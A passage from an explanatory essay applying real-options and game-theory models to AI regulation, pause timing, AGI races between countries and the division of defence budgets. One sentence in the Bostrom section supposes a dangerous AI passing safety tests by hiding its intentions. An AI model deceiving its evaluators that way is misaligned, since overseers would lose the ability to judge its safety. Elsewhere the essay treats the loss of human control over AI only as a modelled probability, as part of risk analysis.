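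1. The company may know nothing that the regulator does not. In that case no rule can do better than the regulator choosing the path itself, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that.
2. The speed limit always does at least as well. A company that stays at the limit follows the regulator's own path. A company that stays below it must have a reason to hold back, and because it is more eager than society, society would want to hold back too.

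Suppose expansion is worth 1 to society if the technology is safe and −1 if it is dangerous, and the company bears only half of the harm. Society benefits if the chance that the technology is safe is above 50 per cent, but the company will expand at anything above 33 per cent. The regulator estimates the chance at 60 per cent from its evidence, so it allows the expansion. If the company estimates 30 per cent from its private tests, it holds back, and society is better off than if the regulator had decided. If the company estimates 40 per cent, it expands, as the regulator would have done on its own evidence.

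Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the number of possible levels is finite, the adaptive limit is the only rule that offers this guarantee and that the regulator will never want to replace with a better one. Other rules can offer the same guarantee at the start, for example by also paying a company to expand up to the limit. But the regulator would later want to cancel those payments, because without them a company with bad news would be more likely to stop. A company that expected the cancellation might change its behaviour in advance. The adaptive limit avoids this problem because it is the regulator's best choice in every period.

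The guarantee depends on how good the regulator's information is. A regulator that learns almost nothing may find it best to allow hardly any scaling up, or may set a limit that is much too high. Reporting and testing powers like those Winter and Bullock propose would therefore improve the guarantee. The regulator also has to measure scale, which is simple for a factory but harder for an AI system that thousands of other programs may call on. The proof assumes that the same bad news makes both the company and society want to slow down, so it can fail for a company that earns most when the technology is harmful.

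### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Waiting may also give researchers time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo can model this by letting a dangerous technology become safe at some rate. In more detailed work on AI, that rate is the main unknown.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, lists four ways to slow the leading American companies. The group is a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Axios' *First look* describes its wider plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a slowdown that the United States and China would verify. The domestic options are:

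- a temporary pause in improving the most capable models, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research;
- a rule that companies may use only older models, for instance those at least nine months old, in their AI research;
- a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

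The group prefers the last option if a government can run it well, because that option slows a company only when doing so reduces the risk. It admits that the example figure is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group also warns that companies would press the assessors for favourable judgements and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

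Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay. The limit matters because a rival may catch up. In his model, a company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The hazard of catastrophe is

(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

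where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later model. A delay that adds nothing to S leaves people exposed to the current model for longer.

His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator sets a ceiling of about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies and allows a delay of at most 12 months. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is:

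1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from running, which means a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe within a month. That is 57 times the combined ceiling for the three companies, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times.
2. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity. Reaching the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
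3. The regulator has 30 months in total, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no rule can keep both promises.

Gan then describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed value. For the first year, all computing power goes to safety research. Computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of that year the company can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest keeps going to safety research. At that minimum productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. The loss is this small because most of the value comes in the later years, when computing power is much greater.

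During the 30 months of the plan, however, customers receive no computing power, so the company earns nothing from them. The model still assumes that computing power doubles every six months, a 32-fold increase over the period that investors might not fund. If the regulator can be sure that productivity is at least the assumed value, a plan with a smaller loss is available. Safety research gets all the computing power for only 7.5 months, and customers get about 39 per cent of it afterwards. The five-year loss is then 4.1 per cent, and the risk is again 8 per cent.

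The length of the period, the 75 per cent risk, the number of companies and the allowed delay are the AI Futures Project's judgements. It offered them as examples and stressed its uncertainty, so these results are not estimates of the real danger. The productivity of safety research is likewise derived from a guess by the project that careful regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to achieve the reduction, a month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

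Slowing down can be harmful if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, minimum shares of computing power raise the risk in the scenario by 5.4 percentage points, and the rule about older models raises it by 16.8, because the company spends longer running dangerous systems. A regulator also has to choose whether to leave the risk or the delay uncertain. Fixed shares of computing power set the dates, so the risk depends on how productive research is. Under a ceiling on risk, the delay depends on that productivity instead, and at half the assumed level Gan's ceiling would lead to a delay of 25 months rather than 12.

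The plan to do safety research first depends heavily on that research staying useful for later models. If half of the knowledge becomes useless as AI advances, the plan works only if research is more productive than Gan assumed. The ceiling on the hazard also protects less by itself than it seems to, because a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance under the plan is 8 per cent only because the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time.

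### The lives that delay costs

Gan reports lost services and the risk of catastrophe separately. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence with waiting by a single measure, the expected years of life of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

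His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure is roughly how long people would live if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching now carries a chance x that everyone dies, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below 97 per cent. This result depends on the size of the gain in lifespan. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, x would have to be below 33 per cent.

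That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When people can wait, they have to weigh the reduction in risk against the deaths that occur before the launch. In Bostrom's model, people with an average of 40 years left to live each have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in each year before the launch. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly 2.5 per cent of the chance that the launch would succeed. The table applies a simple version of the model, without discounting, to an initial risk of 50 per cent.

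| Fall in the risk each year, as a share of what remains | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In the table, the best wait is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur while we wait, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. A discount rate of 3 per cent a year lengthens the best wait, because the distant years of a very long life then count for less. A large improvement in the quality of life shortens it.

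Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then test and modify the system itself instead of studying only its weaker predecessors. He expects a burst of progress for weeks or months, then about a year of slower but still rapid work, after which the gains shrink. In many of his scenarios it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases it is even worth speeding up development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

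He also adds safety tests, so the launch date depends on what people learn from them. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and a system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. The average risk is 50 per cent before any test, and it falls to about 20 per cent after one pass or rises to about 80 per cent after one failure. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. Testing adds a quasi-option value because people can wait longer when the danger proves high. The plan requires tests that a dangerous system cannot pass by hiding its intentions, and decision-makers who will act on a failure.

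The model attributes far too many deaths to a delay of a few years because it assumes that 2.5 per cent of the world's population dies each year. The actual figure, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.75 per cent. People have an average of 40 years left to live, but far fewer than one in 40 will die next year because most deaths come towards the end of that period. With realistic death rates, the best wait would be longer than in the table.

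### Who counts, and who decides

Bostrom leaves out future generations, although much of his earlier work argued for their importance. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this omission the most striking feature of Bostrom's paper and describes the position it supports as abhorrent. If everyone dies, the loss includes all the people who would have lived later, whereas a delay leaves most of them unaffected.

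Counting future generations makes the best wait much longer. Suppose their loss from extinction is ten times the 1,400 years that each living person could gain. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from about 9 years to about 39, and the risk at launch falls from 19 per cent to under 1 per cent. Deaths during the delay still count, but they no longer dominate the result.

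Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures how long and how well people live and mostly ignores what they want. He thinks most ordinary people would flatly reject a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1 per cent chance that AI soon kills them. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. That argument covers only people alive now, and the model leaves out the wish some people have for humanity to continue after their own death.

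Because the simple calculation uses an average, it treats a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 90 per cent of people, with very long lives for the rest. Few people would think a government entitled to choose the second. Häggström argues that a decision of this kind needs informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. Consent would be hard to obtain because, in Bostrom's results, the best launch date varies from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off usually makes the best date earlier.

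Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström is unconvinced, and fears that policymakers will take the conclusion literally while Bostrom can always say that he was only exploring one point of view. Deaths during a delay still count, but the 97 per cent figure should not serve as a limit on acceptable risk.

The analysis also assumes that no other way to extend life will be available soon. Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough could make a much longer delay worthwhile. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they might reasonably wait 50 years for safer AI, since most of them would still be alive then.

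### What a year of delay achieves

These disagreements are easier to see when each model is applied to the same proposal, a delay of one year.

| Model | What the year achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | If no disaster occurs, the estimated chance of one falls from 20 to about 19 per cent | A year of higher output |
| Gans, if harms appear only in use | Nothing | A year of benefits, and a later discovery of any harm |
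| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Whatever news arrives with time | A year of benefits, if the technology is safe |
| Gan | All later hazard falls by 64 per cent with the usual safety research, or 94 per cent with all computing power on safety | Lost services and longer exposure to the current model |
| Bostrom | A fall in risk that is largest just after the system first exists | The deaths of people whom superintelligence might have saved |

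In the first three rows, waiting can change only what people know about the danger. In Gan's model, waiting makes AI safer, but the regulator sets its rule in advance and learns nothing that would change it, so the benefit is not quasi-option value. Someone who wants a delay because it would make AI safer has to show that companies or governments will pay for safety research and that the research will work.

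Gan and Bostrom also differ on when to pause. Gan finds that a 12-month pause is best at the start of his 18-month period if research stays equally productive and knowledge keeps its value. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best start moves to about the ninth month, which is closer to Bostrom's advice. Even then, the later start only lowers the risk from 30 per cent to 27. A strict ceiling on monthly risk can also rule out the later pause, if the risk exceeds the ceiling before the pause begins.

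Bostrom and Gan also treat the growth of computing power during a pause differently. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, because AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the added computing power later lets the company pass more quickly through the stages where its models are dangerous to run. Gan assumes that the danger of advancing rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, a rapid catch-up could cancel the benefit.

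Researchers could test part of this now by applying safety methods developed on one generation of AI models to the next and measuring how much of the protection remains. If most of it remains, the case for an early pause is strong. If little remains, a pause is worth more later, provided that developers can still stop then.

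## Why competition can remove the value of waiting

A real option is worth holding only if nobody else can take the opportunity in the meantime. The calculations of the best time to launch AI assume that a single decision-maker can postpone the launch for everyone. In practice, several companies and countries are developing AI, and if one waits, a rival may launch first.

In Pindyck's example, a firm can build a widget factory now for a gain of $300, or wait a year, which is worth $386. If a rival has more than about a 22 per cent chance of taking the whole market during that year, the firm should build now.

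### Racing and mutual delay

Economists call models that combine real options with rivalry "option games". *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) describes the extreme case, in which two identical firms can make the same investment and the first to invest takes everything. Each wants to invest just before the other, so both keep choosing earlier dates until investing is barely profitable. Waiting then has no value, and the ordinary NPV rule applies again.

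Weeds's main model is less extreme. Two firms compete for a patent whose value fluctuates. Once a firm has paid for its research, it has a constant chance per year of making the discovery, so the firm that starts second can still win. Starting first lets a firm do research without competition for a while, but it also gives the rival a reason to hurry.

When two firms compete, one may start early to stop the other from doing so, at the point where leading and following are worth the same. Or both may hold back because neither wants to set off a race. Weeds compares firms that hold back to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints for the finish.

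The table applies the model's formulas to research that costs 1 and has a 2 per cent chance of success each year. The interest rate is 4 per cent and the patent's value has no expected growth.

| Volatility of the patent's value | A firm without rivals starts when the patent is worth | Two competing firms start when it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 | 4.3 (first firm) and 7.1 (second firm) |
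| 40% | 11.2 | 14.9 (both firms) |

Competition brings the first investment forward when volatility is low, but when volatility is high it can delay investment beyond the point that a lone firm would choose. An early race is still possible in the bottom row, because a firm that expects its rival to start early will do the same, but the race would leave both firms worse off.

Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort found in *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* (1999) that when uncertainty is great, firms can jointly delay investment instead of racing to invest first. When they do race, one firm's best choice can be to invest at a negative net present value.

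Going first can be a disadvantage. Outcomes in Huisman and Kort's *Strategic investment in technological innovations* (2003) range from a race to a game in which the second firm does better. The second firm can do better when a better technology is likely to arrive soon, because the first firm is stuck with the old one, as Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004) explain in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*. The second firm may also learn from the first firm's results, which Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003) model in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*. When going second is better, each firm may wait for the other to go first.

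### When a catastrophe would harm everyone

In these models, a firm whose project fails loses only its own money. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race in which failure harms every player. Two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tan takes to mean AI that outperforms people at all mental work. The payoffs to the leader, which deploys first, and to the follower are

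L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of safe AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, and π is the chance that it is safe. S is the follower's share of the benefits. If the AGI is unsafe, each country loses D, whichever of them deployed it.

A country is indifferent between leading and following when L equals F. The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears on both sides of that equation and cancels out, which leaves

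V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

If AGI is worth more than V_P, each country would rather lead than follow, however terrible the catastrophe. But the leader expects a net gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Between these two values, both countries race to deploy even though the winner of the race expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A larger D raises V_S but leaves V_P unchanged, so the range widens. If the follower gets nothing, the width of the range is (1 − π)D/π.

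Suppose AGI is worth 30, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the follower gets no share. The table shows the payoffs for catastrophes of different sizes.

| Loss to each country in a catastrophe, D | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following | Advantage of leading | Values of AGI at which the leader deploys at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | None |
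| 50 | 4 | −10 | 14 | 12.5 to 25 |
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 | 12.5 to 37.5 |
| 200 | −26 | −40 | 14 | 12.5 to 62.5 |

When D is 100, both countries would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get zero. But a country that expects its rival to deploy would lose 6 by deploying first and 20 by waiting, so it deploys first.

Even when D is 50 and the leader gains 4, the follower loses 10. Tan therefore also calculates the value at which deployment benefits the two countries together:

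V_social = [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π

With D at 100 this is 62.5, five times the value at which the countries start racing.

The countries ignore the size of the catastrophe, but they do respond to its probability, because the leader wins no prize if AGI is unsafe. In this example, neither country would want to lead if the chance that AGI is safe fell below one in three.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive if its rival also holds back, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

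Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose D is 100 and a country believes that its AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Leading then seems to reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 10, and the value at which the country would deploy falls from 12.5 to zero. Tan concludes that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race by itself, and might accelerate it.

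### Making the leader pay or share

The catastrophe cancels out because both countries suffer it equally, so a penalty that only the leader pays would restore a reason to wait. Tan proposes that developers set aside money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's formula, the penalty has to be 2D, or 200 when D is 100, to make the leader take account of both countries' losses.

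In that formula, the developer pays the penalty only if the AGI proves unsafe. Under the proposal, a developer without a certificate loses the money even if the AGI proves safe. Because this penalty is certain, it can be smaller, and 40 would be enough in this example.

No developer could set aside anything close to the cost of global ruin. Tan accepts this and expects liability to work best for severe accidents that people survive. But even a partial penalty would narrow the range in which countries deploy at a loss. When the developers are countries, someone would also need the power to hold their money and refuse to return it.

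The other remedy is to share the prize. Under a "windfall clause", the winner promises part of its gains to others. Racing stops below the socially best value if the follower's share is at least

S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

With D at 100, the follower needs a 40 per cent share. As D grows, the required share approaches one half, where leading has no advantage.

The difficulty is that the winner has to keep its promise after it has won. Huisman and colleagues describe the same problem between firms. The leader cannot credibly promise to pay the follower after making its own investment, so the follower has no reason to stay out of the race. It would be even harder to make a country with a decisive military lead keep its promise.

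### How far the cancellation holds

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, which may be too pessimistic. If the follower received a quarter of the benefits, the value at which the countries start racing would double from 12.5 to 25.

The assumption that both countries suffer equally fits human extinction better than it fits smaller disasters. Suppose the leader would lose 100 in an accident and the follower only 30, perhaps because the accident happens inside the leader's power grid. With the other numbers unchanged, the leader's extra expected loss is 0.2 × 70 = 14, which cancels the whole advantage of leading.

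The result depends most on the assumption that the race is already under way. Tan compares leading only with following, and leaves out the possibility that both countries wait. Suppose that if one country holds back, there is a chance q that the other deploys at once, and otherwise neither does. Holding back is then worth −q(1 − π)D, and it is better than leading in the example if q is below

- 30 per cent when D is 100;
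- 65 per cent when D is 200;
- 93 per cent when D is 1,000.

A worse catastrophe therefore favours restraint if there is some chance that the rival will hold back too. The severity of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision completely only when a country is sure that its rival will deploy immediately and with the same risk.

Delay can also matter when the rival is sure to deploy eventually. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time. If holding back meant that the rival deployed a little later, when its AGI had an 85 per cent chance of being safe rather than 80 per cent, the expected loss from catastrophe would fall by 5 per cent of D. If D is above 280, that reduction is larger than the advantage of leading.

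Tan's thresholds also do not depend on how uncertain the value of AGI is, because they come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment. The model therefore cannot produce the mutual delay that Weeds found under high volatility.

### When mutual restraint is stable

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon model a race in which both countries can hold back. Each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to safety. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If one or both accelerate, both bear an expected loss of c.

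When its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, but loses c. If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If c exceeds the gain, mutual restraint is stable because neither country benefits from accelerating alone.

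Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the better chance of being first is worth 24. The table shows one country's payoffs when c is 40.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 60 | −4 |
| Accelerate | 44 | 20 |

A country's best reply to restraint is restraint, but its best reply to acceleration is still to accelerate, which leaves it better off than restraint would by the same 24, however large c is. The shared cost again cancels out, because one reckless country is enough to impose it on both. If two reckless countries created more risk than one, the cost would cancel only partly.

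A large potential loss, c, therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. In this example, a country should hold back if it puts the chance of its rival holding back above 24/c. That threshold is 60 per cent when c is 40 and 24 per cent when c is 100, so countries need less trust in each other as the potential loss grows.

According to Tan, the conclusions differ because Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, whereas in Tan's model the rival is already accelerating. The two results are compatible. But a country in the middle of a race can still slow down, and its rival may respond, so the start of a race does not by itself determine whether waiting has value.

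Abraham and colleagues also model a series of rounds in which AGI may arrive at any time, and each country can punish the other's acceleration by accelerating in later rounds. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, the threat of later punishment deters less.

Restraint is also harder when the countries are unequal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They too find that a mutual pause is stable if the catastrophe would be severe enough. In some cases, however, the leading country prefers to pause while the one behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Both countries are most tempted to race when they are almost level.

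Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable pause is becoming more plausible, citing open letters and opinion polls that show growing concern about AI. These are weak evidence of governments' views and of whether each government expects the other to stop, which matters just as much in a model where countries need to trust each other.

### Whose option is it?

An option that is valuable to society may be worthless to each of the people who could preserve it. In the valley example, the quasi-option value of 3 belongs to a government that alone decides whether to build the dam. Suppose instead that two companies have permission to build and the first to start gets the site. If one waits for the biological research, the other floods the valley before the results arrive. The research is still worth waiting for, but neither company can benefit from it by waiting alone.

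A calculation that the world would gain from a year's delay in deploying AI supports a rule or agreement covering all the companies able to deploy it, but does not show that any one company would gain by delaying. A company's decision to race is poor evidence that delay has no value, since in Tan's model companies race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off.

Monitoring can restore some of individual developers' option to wait. If inspections show that the nearest rival is years behind, the leader has time to wait for better evidence. But if they show that the leader is about to deploy, the rival may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, so that a country that learns it is losing still has something to gain by holding back.

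## Dividing a defence budget when some damage is permanent

A government can decide without its rivals' agreement how much to spend protecting its population from AI-enabled attacks, but it has to divide a limited budget between threat domains, which are classes of attack or accident with their own means of harm and repair. In some domains the damage is permanent. Permanent damage deserves more weight than damage people can repair, but how much more money it deserves depends on several other quantities. The examples use invented numbers to show how the calculation works.

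### How much more a permanent loss counts

Suppose an attack causes a loss of *a* each year until people repair the damage after T years. At a discount rate r, the present value of the loss is

a × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

If nobody can ever repair the damage, the present value is a/r. Dividing the second amount by the first gives a duration weight, which shows how many times worse the permanent loss is:

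W = 1 / (1 − e^(−rT))

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the present value of a permanent yearly loss is about 17 times that of the same loss repaired after two years. At 10 per cent, it is about 5.5 times.

| Time to repair | Weight at 1% | Weight at 3% | Weight at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 201 | 67.2 | 20.5 |
| 2 years | 50.5 | 17.2 | 5.52 |
| 10 years | 10.5 | 3.86 | 1.58 |
| 30 years | 3.86 | 1.69 | 1.05 |

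The bottom row shows why an estimate of repair time is more useful than a label such as "recoverable". At a discount rate of 10 per cent, damage that takes thirty years to repair causes almost as great a loss as permanent damage.

Three adjustments can change the weight considerably. The first is the cost of the repair, which the formula leaves out. If the repair costs five times the yearly loss, the weight for a two-year repair at a 3 per cent discount rate falls from 17 to about 4.8. The second is growth in the yearly loss, which raises the weight, as it did in Hells Canyon. Growth of 1 per cent a year raises it from 17 to about 25. The third is the chance that something else would have destroyed the damaged asset. If that chance is 2 per cent a year, the analyst should add it to the discount rate, which lowers the weight from 17 to about 10.

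Deaths need separate treatment because the figures that governments use for the value of preventing a death already cover all the years the victim would have lived. Multiplying such a figure by 17 counts those years twice.

### Where the next billion does most good

The duration weight gives the size of a loss. To divide a budget, a government also needs to know how likely each attack is and how much spending reduces that likelihood.

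Let p be the chance of an attack without any protection and L the present value of the loss. Suppose that spending x billion on protection lowers the chance to p × e^(−kx). With k = 0.1, each extra billion removes about 10 per cent of whatever chance is left, so the first billion achieves more than the tenth. At the best division of the budget, the last billion prevents the same expected loss in both domains:

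k₁ p₁ L₁ e^(−k₁x₁) = k₂ p₂ L₂ e^(−k₂x₂)

If the two sides were unequal, the government could reduce the total expected loss by moving money to the domain with the larger one. When k is the same in both domains and the total budget is B, the permanent attack should receive

B/2 + ln(p₁L₁ / p₂L₂) / (2k)

where the subscript 1 stands for the permanent attack and 2 for the repairable one. If the formula gives more than B, the permanent attack gets everything, and if it gives less than zero, it gets nothing.

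Suppose a defence budget of 20 billion is divided between an attack that causes a repairable loss of 100 and one that causes a permanent loss of 1,720. Both attacks do the same damage each year, but the permanent loss is 17.2 times as large because the damage never ends, whereas the repairable damage lasts two years, with future losses discounted at 3 per cent a year. If the permanent attack is one tenth as likely as the repairable one, defence against it should get about 12.7 billion. If it is one fiftieth as likely, defence against it should get about 4.7 billion.

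The table shows the expected loss that remains under four ways of dividing the money, assuming the repairable attack has a 10 per cent chance without protection.

| Share for the permanent attack | Expected loss if it is one tenth as likely | Expected loss if it is one fiftieth as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.6 | 4.8 |
| Half | 10.0 | 4.9 |
| The best share (12.7 or 4.7 billion) | 9.6 | 4.3 |
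| Everything | 12.3 | 10.5 |

Irreversibility therefore gives the permanent attack more weight in the calculation, but not absolute priority. In the last column, a government that always put permanent damage first would face more than twice the lowest expected loss it could have achieved. An even split does nearly as well as the best division in both columns, so rough estimates of the probabilities may be good enough to avoid the worst mistakes.

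Absolute priority is right in some cases. With these numbers, defence against the permanent attack should get the whole budget if that attack is at least 43 per cent as likely as the repairable one, and nothing if it is less than about 1/127 as likely. The right split also depends on the size of the budget. If the permanent attack is one tenth as likely, defence against it should get all of the first 5.4 billion, and the government should split any further money equally between the two. A poor government may therefore be right to spend everything on one domain, even though a rich one facing the same risks should cover both.

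How much each billion reduces the risk matters as much as how long the damage lasts. Suppose each billion removes only about 2 per cent of the chance of the permanent attack, but still removes 10 per cent of the chance of the other attack. If the permanent attack is one tenth as likely as the other, the best amount to spend on it then falls from 12.7 billion to 7.8 billion.

*Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (Akbari and MacKenzie, 2025) presents a model of this kind for Iowa. It covers 16 hazards and 52 possible projects, each of which reduces the probability of a hazard or its damage by a fixed proportion. The model puts a dollar value on deaths, injuries and other losses, and selects the projects that most reduce the total expected loss within a budget.

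Their figures show that a rare hazard can account for most of the expected deaths. A severe tornado has a 64 per cent chance each year and kills about one person on average. A severe outbreak of human disease has a 1 per cent chance and would kill about 8,400. Multiplying each hazard's probability by its deaths shows that disease accounts for about 98 per cent of the expected deaths from all 16 hazards.

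The Iowa model counts the customers who lose power in a cyberattack or a storm, but not how long they are without it, and it applies one dollar value per customer to every hazard. Losing power for an hour would therefore count the same as losing it for a month. Officials could correct this by weighting outages by duration, if they had estimates of repair times.

### Committing now or keeping a reserve

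Under the marginal rule, a government spends its whole budget at once. If it expects to learn more about a threat, it could instead hold some money in reserve. The reserve's quasi-option value is the advantage of being able to use what the government learns.

Suppose a government has enough money to protect one of two domains, A or B. If it spends the money on A now, it cannot get the money back, and B faces an expected later loss of 50. If it holds the money until the threat is clearer, it can avoid the loss in B, but there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack on A in the meantime.

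| Damage from an attack on A | Expected loss from holding | Expected loss from committing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable, 100 | 5 | 50 | Hold |
| Permanent, 1,720 | 86 | 50 | Commit |

Permanent damage changes the answer because it makes waiting more costly. The two choices are equally good when an attack on A would cost 1,000. With the yearly damage used in these figures and a 3 per cent discount rate, an attack would cost that much if repairs took about 29 years, so the government should hold its reserve if it can repair the damage sooner.

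The result also depends on whether damage in B would be permanent too. If it would, the same weight raises the expected loss there from 50 to about 860, and holding becomes the better choice again. Anyone arguing for early commitment therefore has to show that damage in the domain it would protect would last longer than damage elsewhere.

The expected loss from holding a reserve grows the longer the government holds it. If the chance of an attack on A is 5 per cent a year, the expected permanent loss passes 50 after about seven months, while the expected repairable loss takes more than 13 years to reach 50.

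Holding a reserve is useful only if the warning comes in time. In the repairable case, the government needs just over a 10 per cent chance of a timely warning to prefer the reserve, because it loses so little by waiting. In the permanent case, it would not prefer the reserve even if a timely warning were certain.

Committing money to A is easier to justify if the government can move its defences later. If it could recover half the value of the money spent on A and use it to protect B, committing would cost 25 instead of 50, and would be right for any loss in A above 500. Staff, laboratories and computers that several domains can use are easier to move than equipment that works against only one kind of attack.

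### Attackers who move to what is left open

Unlike floods, attackers can often respond to new defences by choosing a different target, so the chance of an attack on any given target depends on how the government has divided its budget.

Suppose an attacker gains equally from a repairable and a permanent attack and attempts whichever is more likely to succeed. Without protection, the repairable attack succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the permanent one 5 per cent of the time. As before, each billion spent on a domain cuts the chance of success there by about 10 per cent.

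After the government has spent 23 billion on the repairable domain, an attack there still succeeds slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. The attacker continues to prefer that attack, and the expected loss per attempt is about 5. If the government spends one more billion there, the chance of success falls to 4.5 per cent, the attacker switches to the permanent domain, and the expected loss rises to 86. If the government instead spends that billion on the permanent domain, the attacker has no reason to switch and the expected loss stays at about 5.

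Vicki Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson found a similar effect in *Choosing What to Protect*. In their model, protecting one location makes an attack on the others more likely, and a defender may prefer to leave a location vulnerable even when protecting it better would cost nothing.

The best division of the budget changes when an attacker wants to do as much expected damage as possible. In the earlier case where money works poorly against the permanent attack, each billion removes only 2 per cent of that attack's chance of success. Against accidents or natural hazards, the government should spend 7.8 of its 20 billion on the permanent domain, because money achieves more in the other domain. But the attacker would then choose the permanent attack every time, and the 12.2 billion spent on the other domain would be wasted. With the success rates above, the government should put all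 20 billion into the permanent domain, which lowers the expected loss per attempt from about 74 to 58.

The right division of the budget therefore depends on what attackers want. A criminal gang that makes its money from ransoms gains little from an attack that leaves nothing to restore, while a group that wants mass casualties may be interested only in permanent damage.

Diversion is less of a problem for defences that cover every target, because an attacker cannot escape them by choosing another site. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, adds such defences, including border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, to a basic case in which protecting one site does nothing for the others. These measures are most attractive where possible targets are almost unlimited, since guarding a few sites then achieves little.

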